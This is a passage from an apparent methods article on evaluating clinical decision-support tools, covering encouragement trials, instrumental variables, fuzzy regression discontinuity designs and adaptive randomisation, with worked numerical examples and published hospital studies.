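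Researchers can reduce this bias by sending both groups a prompt to review the patient and including a link to the score for only one group. The trial then measures the benefit of the score to clinicians who are already alert, which may be smaller than its benefit in ordinary care. Analysts can also look for a ward where staff ignore the score whether or not they get a prompt. If the prompt changes outcomes there, it must do so by some means other than use of the score.

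Default settings give clinicians less information about the patient, but they can still affect care directly. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to find 562 patients with advanced cancer, and randomised a default order for a palliative care consultation. Clinicians could opt out if they gave a reason. Consultations rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of patients receiving drug treatment for cancer near the end of life fell from 16% to 6%.

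If the same consultation rates applied to the patients in the second comparison, the complier effect would be −10 ÷ 0.36, or about −28 points. That is very large, given that only 16% of patients under usual care received such treatment. Consultations may have caused most of the reduction, but having to justify an opt-out may also have led some oncologists to reconsider treatment. Both groups had the algorithm, so the trial estimates the effect of the default order for patients the algorithm selected. It cannot show whether selecting patients by algorithm was better than relying on clinicians.

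A complier effect can easily seem to contradict a trial's main result, as in a trial of default hospital orders for palliative care consultation. In *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024) randomised when hospitals introduced the orders for older patients with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that consultations rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, but length of stay did not differ significantly (4.9 and 5 days). Yet AJMC (2024), a journal of managed care, reported a complier effect: the median stay was 9.6% shorter among patients who had a consultation only because of the default.

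The two results are compatible in size, because a 2% difference divided by 0.273 is about 7%. But the complier result can't be stronger evidence than the comparison it comes from. If one analysis finds a clear effect and the other doesn't, the likely cause is a difference between their statistical models, and analysts should resolve the discrepancy before relying on either result.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as use. *A Latent‐factor MCACE Model for Multidimensional Outcomes and Treatment Noncompliance* analyses a trial of a digital journal for people with arthritis. The analysts counted patients as users if they opened the journal at least six times in six months, so the never-users included some who had opened it a few times. The journal may have helped these patients slightly, which would violate the exclusion restriction, so the analysts repeated the analysis with other definitions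 of use.

How use is defined can change the result considerably. If prompts raise any use of a score by 40 percentage points but regular use by 20, the same −0.8 gives a complier effect of −2.0 for any use and −4.0 for regular use. The second figure includes benefits to occasional users but attributes them to regular users. Counting any view of the output as use is usually safer, although the estimate then averages over careful and careless use. If the score also appears in the ward's patient list, logs of who opened it will miss some use.

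Prompt fatigue can violate monotonicity. A doctor who tires of prompts may close them all unread, including one about a patient whose score they would otherwise have looked up. Suppose 45% of admissions are compliers and 5% are defiers, so the difference in use is still 40 percentage points. The score lowers risk by 2 points for compliers and by 6 points for defiers, who include patients the doctor was already worried about. The effect of encouragement is then −0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = −0.6 points. Dividing by 0.40 gives an estimated complier effect of −1.5 points, compared with the true effect of −2. Sending fewer prompts and making the score easy to reach without them should limit this problem.

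Prompts can also change what clinicians do for other patients. If researchers randomise prompts by patient, a doctor who finds the score useful when prompted may start to open it unprompted. If use without a prompt rises from 20% to 35%, the difference in use between the groups falls from 40 to 25 percentage points, and the sample the trial needs rises from 6.25 to 16 times that of a trial with full compliance. Researchers also can no longer tell from the groups what would happen in a hospital that sent no prompts.

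When colleagues share a tool's advice, the logs miss some of its use, which biases the estimated effect. Suppose staff pass on the score by word of mouth for an additional 10% of unprompted admissions. The true difference in use is then 30 percentage points and the effect of encouragement is −0.6, but the logged difference is still 40 points, so the estimated complier effect is −1.5 instead of −2.0. Randomising whole teams or practices avoids much of this sharing but requires a larger sample. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* describes a British trial of access that randomised 19 general practices, because every clinician in a practice could use the software once the practice had installed it.

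### Adding routine data

Encouragement trials need large samples, and a hospital where a tool is widely available usually has many routine records of its use. In *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024) propose EnCounteR, a method that combines trial data with routine data. It treats the routine data as another group in the study that received no encouragement.

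An ordinary encouragement analysis compares average use and average outcomes between groups. EnCounteR also compares how use and outcomes vary with patients' recorded characteristics. In the simplest version, with one characteristic and a constant effect of use, analysts fit two straight lines in each dataset, one relating use to the characteristic and the other relating the outcome to it. The effect of use is

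effect = change in the outcome slope ÷ change in the use slope.

Suppose that in routine data, each extra point of severity goes with 0.4 more views of the score per day and a hospital stay 1.2 days longer. Prompts increase use mostly for milder patients, so in the data collected with prompts, each extra point goes with only 0.1 more views per day and a stay 1.5 days longer. The effect of one more view per day is therefore (1.5 − 1.2) ÷ (0.1 − 0.4) = −1 day. Sicker patients also stay longer for reasons unrelated to the score, including some that nobody recorded. If those reasons have the same relation to severity in both datasets, they add the same amount to the 1.2 and the 1.5, so the subtraction removes them.

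The full method trains a neural network to predict outcomes from use and patient characteristics. Training penalises the network if its errors have a different average or spread with and without encouragement, or if they are correlated with the recorded characteristics. EnCounteR also gives some patients more weight so that the groups have similar characteristics. This produces estimates for different kinds of patients and amounts of use, which a small encouragement trial could rarely provide alone.

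EnCounteR assumes relevance and the exclusion restriction, as an ordinary encouragement analysis does. It also assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the hidden influences on the outcome are unrelated to encouragement. Randomisation guarantees this within the trial, but the unprompted patients in the routine data were not randomised. If their records come from the year before the trial, a change in staffing could be mistaken for an effect of the score, as in a before-and-after study. If the trial has its own unprompted group, researchers can check the assumption by comparing that group with the routine data. Use of the score and outcomes should match after adjustment for recorded differences.

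The method also assumes, in place of monotonicity, that hidden factors do not change how much the tool helps, although they may raise or lower a patient's outcome. This allows EnCounteR to estimate effects for all patients with given characteristics, not only for compliers. The assumption is doubtful for a deterioration score, which may help most when no experienced nurse is present, and the record may not show whether one was.

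Wu, Kuang and colleagues tested EnCounteR on simulated data and on two benchmarks that combined real patient characteristics with simulated treatments and outcomes. In the main simulation, with 2,000 routine records and 600 encouraged cases, its error in estimating effects for individual patients was 23% lower than the best alternative's. On the two benchmarks, the error was 18% and 29% lower. But the main simulation was designed to satisfy the exclusion restriction and the assumption about hidden factors, so it shows how well the method works when both are true. The researchers could not obtain suitable data from a real encouragement study.

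In their simulations, dividing the 600 encouraged cases among two or four kinds of encouragement tended to increase the error. A hospital with a limited number of patients may therefore learn more from one well-chosen prompt than from several.

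## Instrumental variables found in routine care

An encouragement trial creates its own instrument by randomising prompts. Without randomisation, analysts can still look for an instrument in routine records by listing the reasons staff used the tool for some patients and not others, then excluding every reason that depends on the patient's condition. The remaining reasons are usually a date, a technical fault, a staff rota or a cut-off. Walker and colleagues note that an instrument need not cause treatment use, as long as the two are associated. For example, a doctor's previous prescriptions can serve as a proxy for their unmeasured preference.

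An instrument found in routine care has to meet the same four assumptions as a randomised prompt. But without randomisation to guarantee independence, analysts have to argue that it holds.

### Four candidates

| Instrument | Relevance | Independence | Exclusion restriction | Monotonicity | Patients the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether the ward has the tool yet | strong | only after adjustment for ward and date | doubtful if training came with the tool | almost certain | those for whom staff use the tool once they have it |
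| whether the tool is out of service | strong, but for few patients | plausible for sudden faults | only if nothing else failed | almost certain | those for whom staff normally use the tool |
| which clinician is on duty | varies | plausible if a rota decides | doubtful | doubtful | those for whom some clinicians would use the tool and others would not |
| whether the score is above the alert threshold | varies | plausible close to the threshold | only if nothing else changes there | likely | those near the threshold whose care depends on crossing it |

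When a tool is introduced in stages, analysts divide a difference-in-differences estimate by the difference in use. Suppose bad outcomes fall from 10.0% to 9.0% on a ward that gets the tool and from 10.0% to 9.6% on wards still waiting. The effect of access is −0.6 percentage points. If staff on the ward with the tool use it for half the patients, dividing by 0.5 gives an effect of use of −1.2 points. Nobody could use the tool before the launch, so there are no always-users or defiers.

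The order in which wards get the tool can still cause bias, because a hospital may start with the wards that have the keenest staff or the worst recent results. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that one unit at Stanford got the alert in January 2021, another in May and two more in October. An analysis based on these dates would have to assume that the Covid-19 pandemic affected early and late units alike. Training at the launch may also affect care directly, as it can in an encouragement trial.

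A sudden outage has little to do with how ill the patients are, unless the software tends to fail when the hospital is busy. An outage violates the exclusion restriction if the whole record system fails and laboratory results arrive late. Outages also affect few patients, which makes the estimate imprecise. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 admissions a year and the tool is down for 1% of the year. Staff normally use the tool for 40% of patients, and 10% of patients have a bad outcome. The outages would affect about 500 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using the tool would extend about 6.6 percentage points either side of the estimate.

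An outage also measures what happens when clinicians lose a tool they are used to. In the earlier example from Wang and Baiocchi's framework, an outage would suggest that the tool adds 10 points, although it adds only 6 compared with never having had it.

Planned interruptions affect more patients. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, centres alternated between two weeks with software that marks suspicious growths and two weeks without it. Referral rules stayed the same, so the researchers assumed that patients in the two sets of weeks were comparable.

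The clinician on duty can be an instrument if some clinicians open the score more often than others. Analysts should measure how often each clinician opens it for other patients, because including the current patient would let that patient's severity affect the instrument. A clinician's past choices can predict treatment well. In Walker and colleagues' example, doctors who had previously prescribed the smoking-cessation drug varenicline were 24 percentage points more likely to prescribe it to later patients than doctors who had previously prescribed nicotine replacement.

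However, clinicians who often open the score may also be more careful or quicker to order tests, and the analysis would attribute the effects of those habits to the score. This instrument would not have helped in the fertility study mentioned earlier, because use of the dosing tool was completely confounded with doctors' experience.

Monotonicity is also doubtful because it requires a frequent user to open the score for every patient for whom an infrequent user would. One doctor may check the score mainly for feverish patients and another mainly for frail ones. Walker and colleagues report that surveys of doctors' preferences make strict monotonicity implausible. They describe a weaker version, which requires the instrument to change the probability of use in one direction among patients with the same recorded characteristics.

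### Alert thresholds with imperfect uptake

A regression discontinuity is "sharp" if every patient gets the treatment the threshold rule assigns and "fuzzy" if some do not. In *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs*, Geneletti, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2015) treat the threshold as a special case of an instrument. Their example is a British guideline that recommended statins for patients whose predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeded 20%. The discontinuity is fuzzy because some family doctors prescribed statins below that risk or withheld them above it.

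In *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026) set out the three results of a fuzzy analysis: the jump in treatment at the threshold, the jump in the outcome, and the outcome jump divided by the treatment jump. This ratio is the complier effect for patients near the threshold.

Their example is a study by Goulden and colleagues of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. A result above a cut-off, usually 500 ng/mL, was a reason to order a scan with contrast dye, which doctors feared might damage the kidneys. Crossing the cut-off changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). The complier effect of the scan was −0.4 units (−4.9 to 4.0). The ratio of the two estimates implies that crossing the cut-off raised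 the chance of a scan by about 25 percentage points. Even with so many patients, the interval for the scan's effect is too wide to rule out some harm.

For deterioration alerts, a fuzzy regression discontinuity design avoids the bias of using each patient's highest score, because analysts can use a score from before any alert. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) analyses a simplified hospital that scores each patient twice and treats anyone who reaches the threshold either time. To account for patients who reach the threshold only on the second score, analysts divide the jump in outcomes at the first score's threshold by the jump in treatment there.

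In one of Hait's simulations, treatment lowered risk by 4 points. On average, the analysis of highest scores gave an estimated increase of about 1 point, while the fuzzy analysis of first scores gave an estimated reduction of 3.9 points. The fuzzy estimates varied about twice as much from sample to sample, and they are unbiased only if early and late alerts have the same effect.

Hait also shows that a lack of bunching at the threshold can be misleading. If an alert can only lower later scores, a perfectly smooth distribution of highest scores rules out this bias in the model. But if treatment lowers some patients' scores while closer monitoring raises others', the changes can cancel out in the distribution and still bias the estimate. This happened in that simulation, though Hait has not shown that it happens on real wards.

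Hospitals may also change the threshold or update the algorithm during a study. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) proposes a version of the design that allows for these changes. In simulated cardiovascular prevention programmes, this version estimated the complier effect accurately even as the models and thresholds changed.

### Two-stage least squares

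Two-stage least squares extends the simple ratio to include patients' characteristics or several instruments. It fits two regressions:

use = a₀ + a₁Z + a₂X + error

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × (predicted use) + b₂X + error.

Z is the instrument and X is a recorded characteristic, such as the ward or shift. The first regression uses only Z and X to predict how likely staff were to use the tool, so the prediction leaves out the clinician's unrecorded judgement about the patient, which is the source of the confounding. The second regression relates outcomes to predicted use, and b₁ is the estimated effect of use.

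Suppose a rota divides patients between clinicians who use a score often and clinicians who use it less often. The table shows hypothetical results per 1,000 patients in each group.

| Clinicians | Score used, bad outcome | Score used, good outcome | Not used, bad outcome | Not used, good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frequent users | 60 | 390 | 34 | 516 |
| infrequent users | 48 | 252 | 52 | 648 |

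Without any X, predicted use of the score is 45% for patients of frequent users and 30% for other patients. Bad outcomes occur in 9.4% of the first group and 10.0% of the second, so b₁ is −0.6 ÷ 0.15, or −4.0 percentage points. A direct comparison would show a bad-outcome rate 7.5 points higher in patients for whom the score was used than in those for whom it was not.

Both regressions normally need to include the same characteristics. Walker and colleagues recommend software that fits the two stages together, because running them separately ignores the uncertainty in predicted use and usually gives incorrect confidence intervals. If the instrument is the clinician on duty, the intervals also have to account for similarity among patients seen by the same clinician.

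The ratio assumes only two options. *Instrumental variable analysis with categorical treatment* (Kazemi and Olsen, 2024) shows that it generally fails with three or more. Suppose frequent users open a new algorithm for 15 more patients in every 100 than infrequent users do, but infrequent users would have opened an older score for 10 of those 15. If the algorithm lowers risk by 3 points compared with no score and has the same effect as the older score, the ratio gives −1 point, which matches neither comparison. Leaving out patients with the older score does not generally solve the problem, because clinicians chose who got it.

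### Small violations and weak instruments

As with randomised prompts, dividing by the difference in use magnifies the bias from any flaw in the instrument. Suppose the frequent users in the example also examine their patients more often, which lowers bad outcomes by 0.3 percentage points whether or not they open the score. The bias is −0.3 ÷ 0.15, or −2 points, so half of the apparent 4-point benefit does not come from the score. The same bias would arise if frequent users had slightly healthier patients.

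An instrument can therefore be worse than an ordinary comparison of users and non-users. It has the smaller bias only if

direct effect or imbalance < difference in use × bias of the ordinary comparison.

If adjusting for recorded severity has reduced the bias of the ordinary comparison to 1 point, an instrument that changes use by 15 points is less biased only if its flaw is smaller than 0.15 points. If the ordinary comparison is off by 10 points, the limit is 1.5 points.

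A weak instrument changes use so little that chance differences between the groups dominate. By chance, one group may contain sicker patients, for whom staff use the tool more and who die more often. Dividing one chance difference by the other tends to reproduce the confounded comparison that the instrument was supposed to avoid. Analysts check for this with the F statistic from the first regression. For a single instrument,

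F = (difference in use ÷ its standard error)².

Walker and colleagues report that analysts consider an instrument strong if its F statistic is above 10. If use is 45% in one group and 30% in the other, about 205 independent patients per group are enough to reach that threshold. But with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 38 percentage points either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 2 points either side would take about 75,000 patients per group. The calculation of F must also account for patients who share a clinician, or a few clinicians with many patients will look like a strong instrument.

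*Effect of hospital assignment on mortality for AMI patients* is a real example. Its instrument was how often a municipality had previously sent heart attack patients directly to a hospital that could reopen blocked arteries. The first-stage F-statistic was 12, yet the estimated effect on one-month mortality was −4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.1 to 8.5.

Walker and colleagues explain that analysts can sometimes gain precision by using two datasets. The analysts estimate the instrument's effect on the algorithm's use in one dataset and its effect on outcomes in the other, then divide the second estimate by the first. A hospital group might have detailed software logs from a few wards but mortality records from all of them. This works only if both datasets represent the same population, with the same response to the instrument.

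### Checking an instrument

Analysts usually start by comparing patients' recorded characteristics across values of the instrument. They should divide any difference by the difference in use of the algorithm, because that is the scale on which it will distort the estimate. If frequent users' patients are 0.3 years younger and use differs by 15 percentage points, the imbalance is equivalent to a 2-year age difference between the patients of users and non-users.

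The strongest instrument may not have the best balance. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* considered country, physician's age and physician's specialty as instruments for admission to intensive care. Country seemed the strongest, but the researchers judged specialty to have the best combination of strength and balance.

Outcomes that the tool cannot affect provide another check. If patients of clinicians who often use the tool are less likely to have an infection on arrival, the groups differed before anyone used it. Analysts can also look at patients for whom the instrument does not change whether the tool is used. *Haemoglobin A1c Time‐In‐Range and Mortality in Adults With Diabetes* used how well each clinician's diabetic patients controlled their blood sugar as the instrument, and tested whether it also predicted deaths among people with asthma, lung disease or heart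 failure but no diabetes. Such a link would probably mean that the clinicians differed in other ways that affected survival.

Silent running allows a similar test of the clinician instrument. Analysts group clinicians by how often they used the score after the launch, then compare their patients' outcomes from the silent period. If the rate of bad outcomes was already 0.3 points lower among patients of the later frequent users, the groups must have differed in some way other than their use of the score. Subtracting this difference would change the estimate from −4.0 to −2.0 points, assuming the difference would have stayed the same after the launch. The analysts would need about 155,000 silent-period patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point gap. A non-significant result in a smaller sample can't rule out a bias of 2 points in the estimate.

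Balke and Pearl (1997) give inequalities that any valid instrument must satisfy when the instrument, use and outcome each have two values. If independence and the exclusion restriction hold, the share of patients who would have a bad outcome without the tool is the same in both groups. Therefore,

P(not used, bad outcome | infrequent user) + P(not used, good outcome | frequent user) ≤ 1.

The first probability cannot exceed the share who would do badly without the tool, and the second cannot exceed the share who would do well without it. Those two shares add up to 1. Three more inequalities follow from swapping the groups and from looking at patients for whom clinicians used the tool.

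In the example, the sum above is 0.052 + 0.516 = 0.568, and the largest of the four sums is 0.682. The data pass easily, but the test is not very sensitive. If frequent users harmed patients whose score nobody opened, they would have to raise those patients' rate of bad outcomes from 6% to more than 64% to violate an inequality. The inequalities are more likely to detect a bad instrument when the outcome is common and the instrument changes use only slightly.

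### Bounds without monotonicity

If some patients may be defiers, the ratio no longer gives the complier effect. Independence and the exclusion restriction alone give only upper and lower bounds on the average effect for all patients.

The bounds come from assuming the best and then the worst for every unknown outcome. Among 1,000 patients of frequent users, clinicians used the score for 450, of whom 60 had a bad outcome. If clinicians had also used it for the other 550, between none and all of them might have had a bad outcome, so the risk if the score were used for everyone is between 6.0% and 61.0%. Among 1,000 patients of infrequent users, 700 were treated without the score, of whom 52 had a bad outcome. The other 300 might all have done well or all have done badly without it, so the risk if it were used for no one is between 5.2% and 35.2%. Repeating each calculation with the other group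 gives wider ranges.

The average effect of use therefore lies between 6.0 − 35.2 = −29.2 points and 61.0 − 5.2 = +55.8 points. Balke and Pearl's full formulas give the same bounds for these data. The interval is 85 points wide, which is 100 minus the 15-point difference in use, so adding patients would not narrow it.

Clinical knowledge can narrow the bounds. If the unknown risks average at most 20%, the effect of using the score for everyone lies between −5.2 and +11.8 points, so analysts still can't tell whether it would help or harm. The point estimate of −4.0 depends heavily on monotonicity and describes only compliers.

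### Published evaluations

Instrumental-variable evaluations of machine-learning tools in clinical use appear to be rare. The Stanford study is close to one, but it treated its threshold as sharp, as if every patient who crossed it got an alert. Patients receiving only comfort care were not supposed to get one, and the researchers could not separate them from the rest. The estimated fall of 10.4 percentage points in escalations is therefore the effect of crossing the threshold rather than of getting an alert. If 90% of patients who crossed it got an alert, the alert itself would have reduced escalations by 11.6 points.

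Staff also documented the nurse-physician meetings that the alerts called for, so an analyst could define use as holding a meeting. If staff held one for half the patients above the threshold and none below it, the estimated effect of a meeting would be −20.8 points. This estimate assumes that an alert has no effect without a meeting, which would be false if a nurse read the alert and checked the patient alone.

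The closest example in clinical decision support is a Welsh study of acute kidney injury alerts, which laboratory systems send according to a fixed rule. *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury* (Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues, 2025) used a regression discontinuity with records from 2016 to 2021. It included 861,494 hospital encounters, 5.8% of which generated an alert, and 354,505 community encounters, 2.0% of which did.

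| Outcome | Complier effect, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital | +1.31 | −3.07 to 4.74 |
| Death, community | +2.07 | −3.44 to 6.65 |
| Admission or readmission, hospital | +0.13 | −3.82 to 4.21 |
| Admission or readmission, community | +4.07 | −1.84 to 8.27 |
| Kidney injury coded in hospital records | +5.88 | 2.22 to 7.58 |

Alerts also led to slightly more checks of blood pressure and protein in the urine. Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the alerts had no effect on survival or admissions is too strong, because the hospital interval includes a three-point fall in mortality, which would be an important benefit. The study still makes a large effect near the threshold unlikely, and better coding alone does not help patients.

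Other systems already have thresholds that analysts could use. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Rosenberg, 2025) evaluated alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The alert appeared if the patient's QTc interval, a measure of the heart's electrical recovery time, was at least 500 milliseconds on an earlier electrocardiogram. Doctors complied with 60% of 14,963 alerts. The study compared outcomes by how doctors responded, and also compared outcomes before and after the launch. It found no reduction in the rhythm disturbance, and mortality was higher after the launch.

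A fuzzy analysis could instead compare patients just above and just below 500 milliseconds. It would avoid confounding from doctors' choices, but doctors regard 500 as a warning sign and may be more careful above it even without an alert. Making the same comparison before the launch would show whether outcomes already changed at 500 milliseconds.

### Using a complier effect for decisions about everyone

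Some object to complier effects because hospitals make decisions about patients, wards or staff, and nobody can identify the compliers in advance. A different instrument would also have different compliers and perhaps a different effect. In the example, making the score compulsory would extend its use to another 625 of every 1,000 patients, made up of the 550 never-users and half of the 150 compliers. If the complier effect of −4 points applied to all of them, there would be 25 fewer bad outcomes. If the score had no effect on never-users, there would be only 3 fewer. The figure of 25 is implausible here because the score would have to prevent 22 of the 34 bad outcomes among never-users.

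Defenders of complier effects can reply that the data do not show how never-users would fare with the tool, so any estimate of the effect for everyone relies on an assumption. Reporting the complier effect keeps the evidence separate from that assumption.

The disagreement is largely about whether patients whose care responds to the instrument benefit as much as everyone else. Walker and colleagues list several assumptions under which the estimate also applies to other patients. The simplest is that the tool has the same effect on every patient, but with an outcome such as death this is possible only if the tool saves everyone, kills everyone or has no effect on anyone. A weaker assumption is that how much the instrument changes a patient's chance of receiving the tool is unrelated to how much that patient benefits. That might hold when the instrument is an outage, but it is doubtful when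 clinicians use the tool for patients they expect it to help.

Mody and colleagues' warning about different forms of encouragement also applies here. A doctor who opens the score out of habit may use it differently from one who must open it to complete a form, so the effect may change under a new policy, even for compliers.

The estimate is most useful when a decision affects roughly the same patients as the instrument did. A fuzzy discontinuity at a score of 65 can inform a decision to move the threshold to 63, but not a decision about patients who score 90. A staggered introduction or an outage is more informative for a hospital deciding whether to keep a tool, because the compliers are the patients for whom staff use it. A hospital considering making the tool compulsory would learn more by randomising the requirement on a few wards.

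## Adaptive randomisation, in which allocation changes as results arrive

In a conventional trial, researchers fix the share of patients assigned to each option at the start. In a response-adaptive trial, they use the results so far to change the shares for later patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines a trial as adaptive only if the researchers set out the possible changes before it begins.

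Researchers may adapt a trial to treat more of its patients well, to estimate an effect more precisely, or to choose the best of several versions of a tool. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, point out that a design gains efficiency for one purpose by collecting less information about everything else. A hospital has to choose its aim first, because a rule that suits one aim can assign more patients to an arm when a rule that suits another would assign fewer.

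### Thompson sampling

Suppose a hospital is comparing two formats of the same alert. In the first 200 cases, split evenly, staff respond promptly to 30 of 100 alerts in format A and 40 of 100 in format B. Thompson sampling is a way of treating more cases well while the trial continues:

1. Before the trial, treat every response rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible for each format. This is a uniform prior.
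2. Update these beliefs with the results. After s prompt responses and f failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which is Beta(31, 71) for format A and Beta(41, 61) for format B.
3. For the next case, draw one rate at random from each distribution and use the format with the higher draw.
4. Record the response, update the distribution and repeat.

Format B's draw is higher about 93% of the time, which is also the probability that B is the better format, given the data and the prior. Without a limit, about 93 of the next 100 cases would get format B. If the hospital caps each format's share at 80%, B would get 80 and A 20. The table assumes true response rates of 30% and 40%.

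| Rule for the next 100 cases | Format A | Format B | Expected prompt responses | Standard error of the difference in this batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal split | 50 | 50 | 35 | 9 points |
| Thompson sampling, 80% cap | 20 | 80 | 38 | 12 points |
| Thompson sampling, no cap | 7 | 93 | 39 | 18 points |

The cap results in about one fewer prompt response but makes the comparison much more precise. It also protects against a false lead, because a 93% probability that B is better is weaker evidence than it may seem. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 23 percentage points. If the formats were equally good, one or the other would still appear at least 93% likely to be better in about 14% of first batches. More data may not settle the matter quickly. If staff respond promptly to 7 of the next 20 alerts in format A and 30 of the next 80 in format B, the probability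 that B is better falls to 92%.

Thompson sampling is one of the methods for solving the "multi-armed bandit" problem, which is named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. On the van der Schaar lab's website, Maxfield, van der Schaar and Bedorf describe the problem as a trade-off between clinical research, which produces knowledge about treatments, and clinical practice, which benefits the participants.

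### Allocating for precision or for choice

If the aim is a precise estimate, the best split depends on how much outcomes vary with each option. With n₁ and n₂ patients and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the estimated difference is

σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂.

For a fixed total sample size, the variance of the estimated difference in mean outcome between two arms is smallest when n₁/n₂ = σ₁/σ₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the arms' sample sizes and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their outcomes. This rule is known as Neyman allocation. Researchers do not know the standard deviations in advance, so they start with an equal split, estimate the standard deviations from the first batch and adjust the split for the next batch.

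For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the example it is 0.46 for format A and 0.49 for format B, so Neyman allocation assigns 48% of cases to A and 52% to B. This lowers the variance by only about 0.1% compared with an equal split. The rule matters more for rare outcomes. If mortality is 1% with one option and 4% with the other, the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.20, and Neyman allocation assigns two-thirds of patients to the option with higher mortality. An equal split would need about 11% more patients for the same precision, but few hospitals would accept the Neyman allocation. Thompson sampling would shift patients towards the option with lower mortality.

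London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, describes an apparent consensus that shifting patients towards the better-performing option makes a two-option trial less efficient than splitting them equally. London adds that adaptive trials seem to perform much better when they have more than two options, a shared control group and outcomes that appear soon after treatment.

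Choosing among several versions of a tool can meet those conditions. Suppose a hospital has four alert formats and 600 cases. An equal split gives each format 150 cases. The hospital could instead try each format on 60 cases, drop the two with the lowest response rates and give the other two 180 more cases each. Those two would then have 240 cases each, which reduces the standard error of the difference between them from about 5.5 to 4.4 percentage points. The hospital learns little about the rejected formats, but it doesn't need a precise estimate of their response rates. The main risk is that the best format does poorly in its first 60 cases and is dropped.

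Thompson sampling is less suited to this choice because, once it assigns nearly all cases to one format, the hospital learns little about the runner-up, the format it most needs for comparison.

The winning format's observed response rate also tends to be higher than its true rate. If all four formats had a true response rate of 35% and each were tested on 150 cases, the highest observed rate would be about 39% on average. A hospital that wants to know how well the chosen format works should test it on new cases or adjust the estimate for the selection.

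### Stopping rules

A stopping rule sets in advance when researchers will look at the results and what they must see to end the trial. They may stop because one option is clearly better, because a useful difference has become unlikely, or because patients are being harmed.

Each additional check of the results increases the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. Suppose a hospital splits cases evenly between two equally good formats, checks the results five times at regular intervals, and stops as soon as either format is 97.5% likely to be better. It will wrongly declare a winner in about 14% of trials, compared with 5% if it checked only at the end. Raising the threshold to about 99.2% at every check brings the rate back to 5%.

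Early stopping also exaggerates the benefit, because a trial stops early only when the difference looks large. At a first look with 100 cases per format, the difference must be about 16 percentage points to reach the 99.2% threshold. If the true difference is 10 points, every trial that stops at that look in favour of the better format will overstate the difference by at least about 6 points. The FDA draft recommends analysis methods that account for the adaptation, and treats a carefully planned early look as one of the less risky changes to a trial.

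### Drift

The biggest practical danger is that patients or care change during the trial. Suppose the formats are equally good, and the hospital now compares them by how many patients have a bad outcome. It enrols patients in batches of 200 and splits the first batch evenly between the formats. The risk of a bad outcome in that batch is 10%. Format B happens to get prompt responses more often, so the hospital assigns it 160 patients in the second batch and gives format A 40. By then winter has ended and the risk is 6%. The table shows the expected numbers of bad outcomes.

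| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| first batch | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| second batch | 2.4 of 40 (6%) | 9.6 of 160 (6%) |
| both batches pooled | 12.4 of 140 (8.9%) | 19.6 of 260 (7.5%) |

The pooled figures make format B look better by 1.3 points because 62% of its patients came from the low-risk batch, compared with 29% of format A's. The date is a confounder even though the hospital randomised every patient. Software that updates its allocation from the pooled figures would assign still more patients to format B.

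Comparing patients within each batch removes the gap, since the difference between formats is zero in both batches. Analysts can then average the differences, using weights they chose before the trial. Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer here. It weights each patient by one divided by their probability of getting the format they received, so a patient with format A counts as two patients in the first batch and five in the second. The weighted risk is 8% for both formats.

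These corrections work well if the hospital changes the allocation only a few times. If it changes the odds after every case, there are no batches with constant odds in which to compare patients. The FDA draft therefore suggests changing the allocation at one or a few planned looks and combining the stages with pre-specified weights. It also mentions re-randomisation tests, in which analysts rerun the allocation rule many times on the recorded outcomes to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. These tests can account for drift, but the trial might then have less power than one with a fixed allocation.

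### Why ordinary intervals can fail without drift

Adaptive allocation can bias an option's simple average even if nothing changes over time. Hadad and colleagues simulated a million trials of two equally good options. They split the first half of the cases evenly, then gave 90% of the second half to whichever option had done better so far. Each option's estimated result was too low on average, because an option that started with bad luck got few further cases to correct its estimate, while one that started with good luck got many.

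The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the alert formats. Suppose format B's true rate of prompt response is 35%, and it is equally likely to get 40 or 30 prompt responses in its first 100 cases. If it gets 40, it is assigned 160 of the next 200 cases; if it gets 30, it is assigned 40. In either case, suppose exactly 35% of the cases in this second batch get a prompt response.

| Format B's start | First batch | Second batch | Simple average | Inverse weighting | Weights of Hadad and colleagues |
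|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lucky | 40 of 100 | 56 of 160 | 36.9% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| unlucky | 30 of 100 | 14 of 40 | 31.4% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| mean of the two | | | 34.2% | 35.0% | 34.6% |

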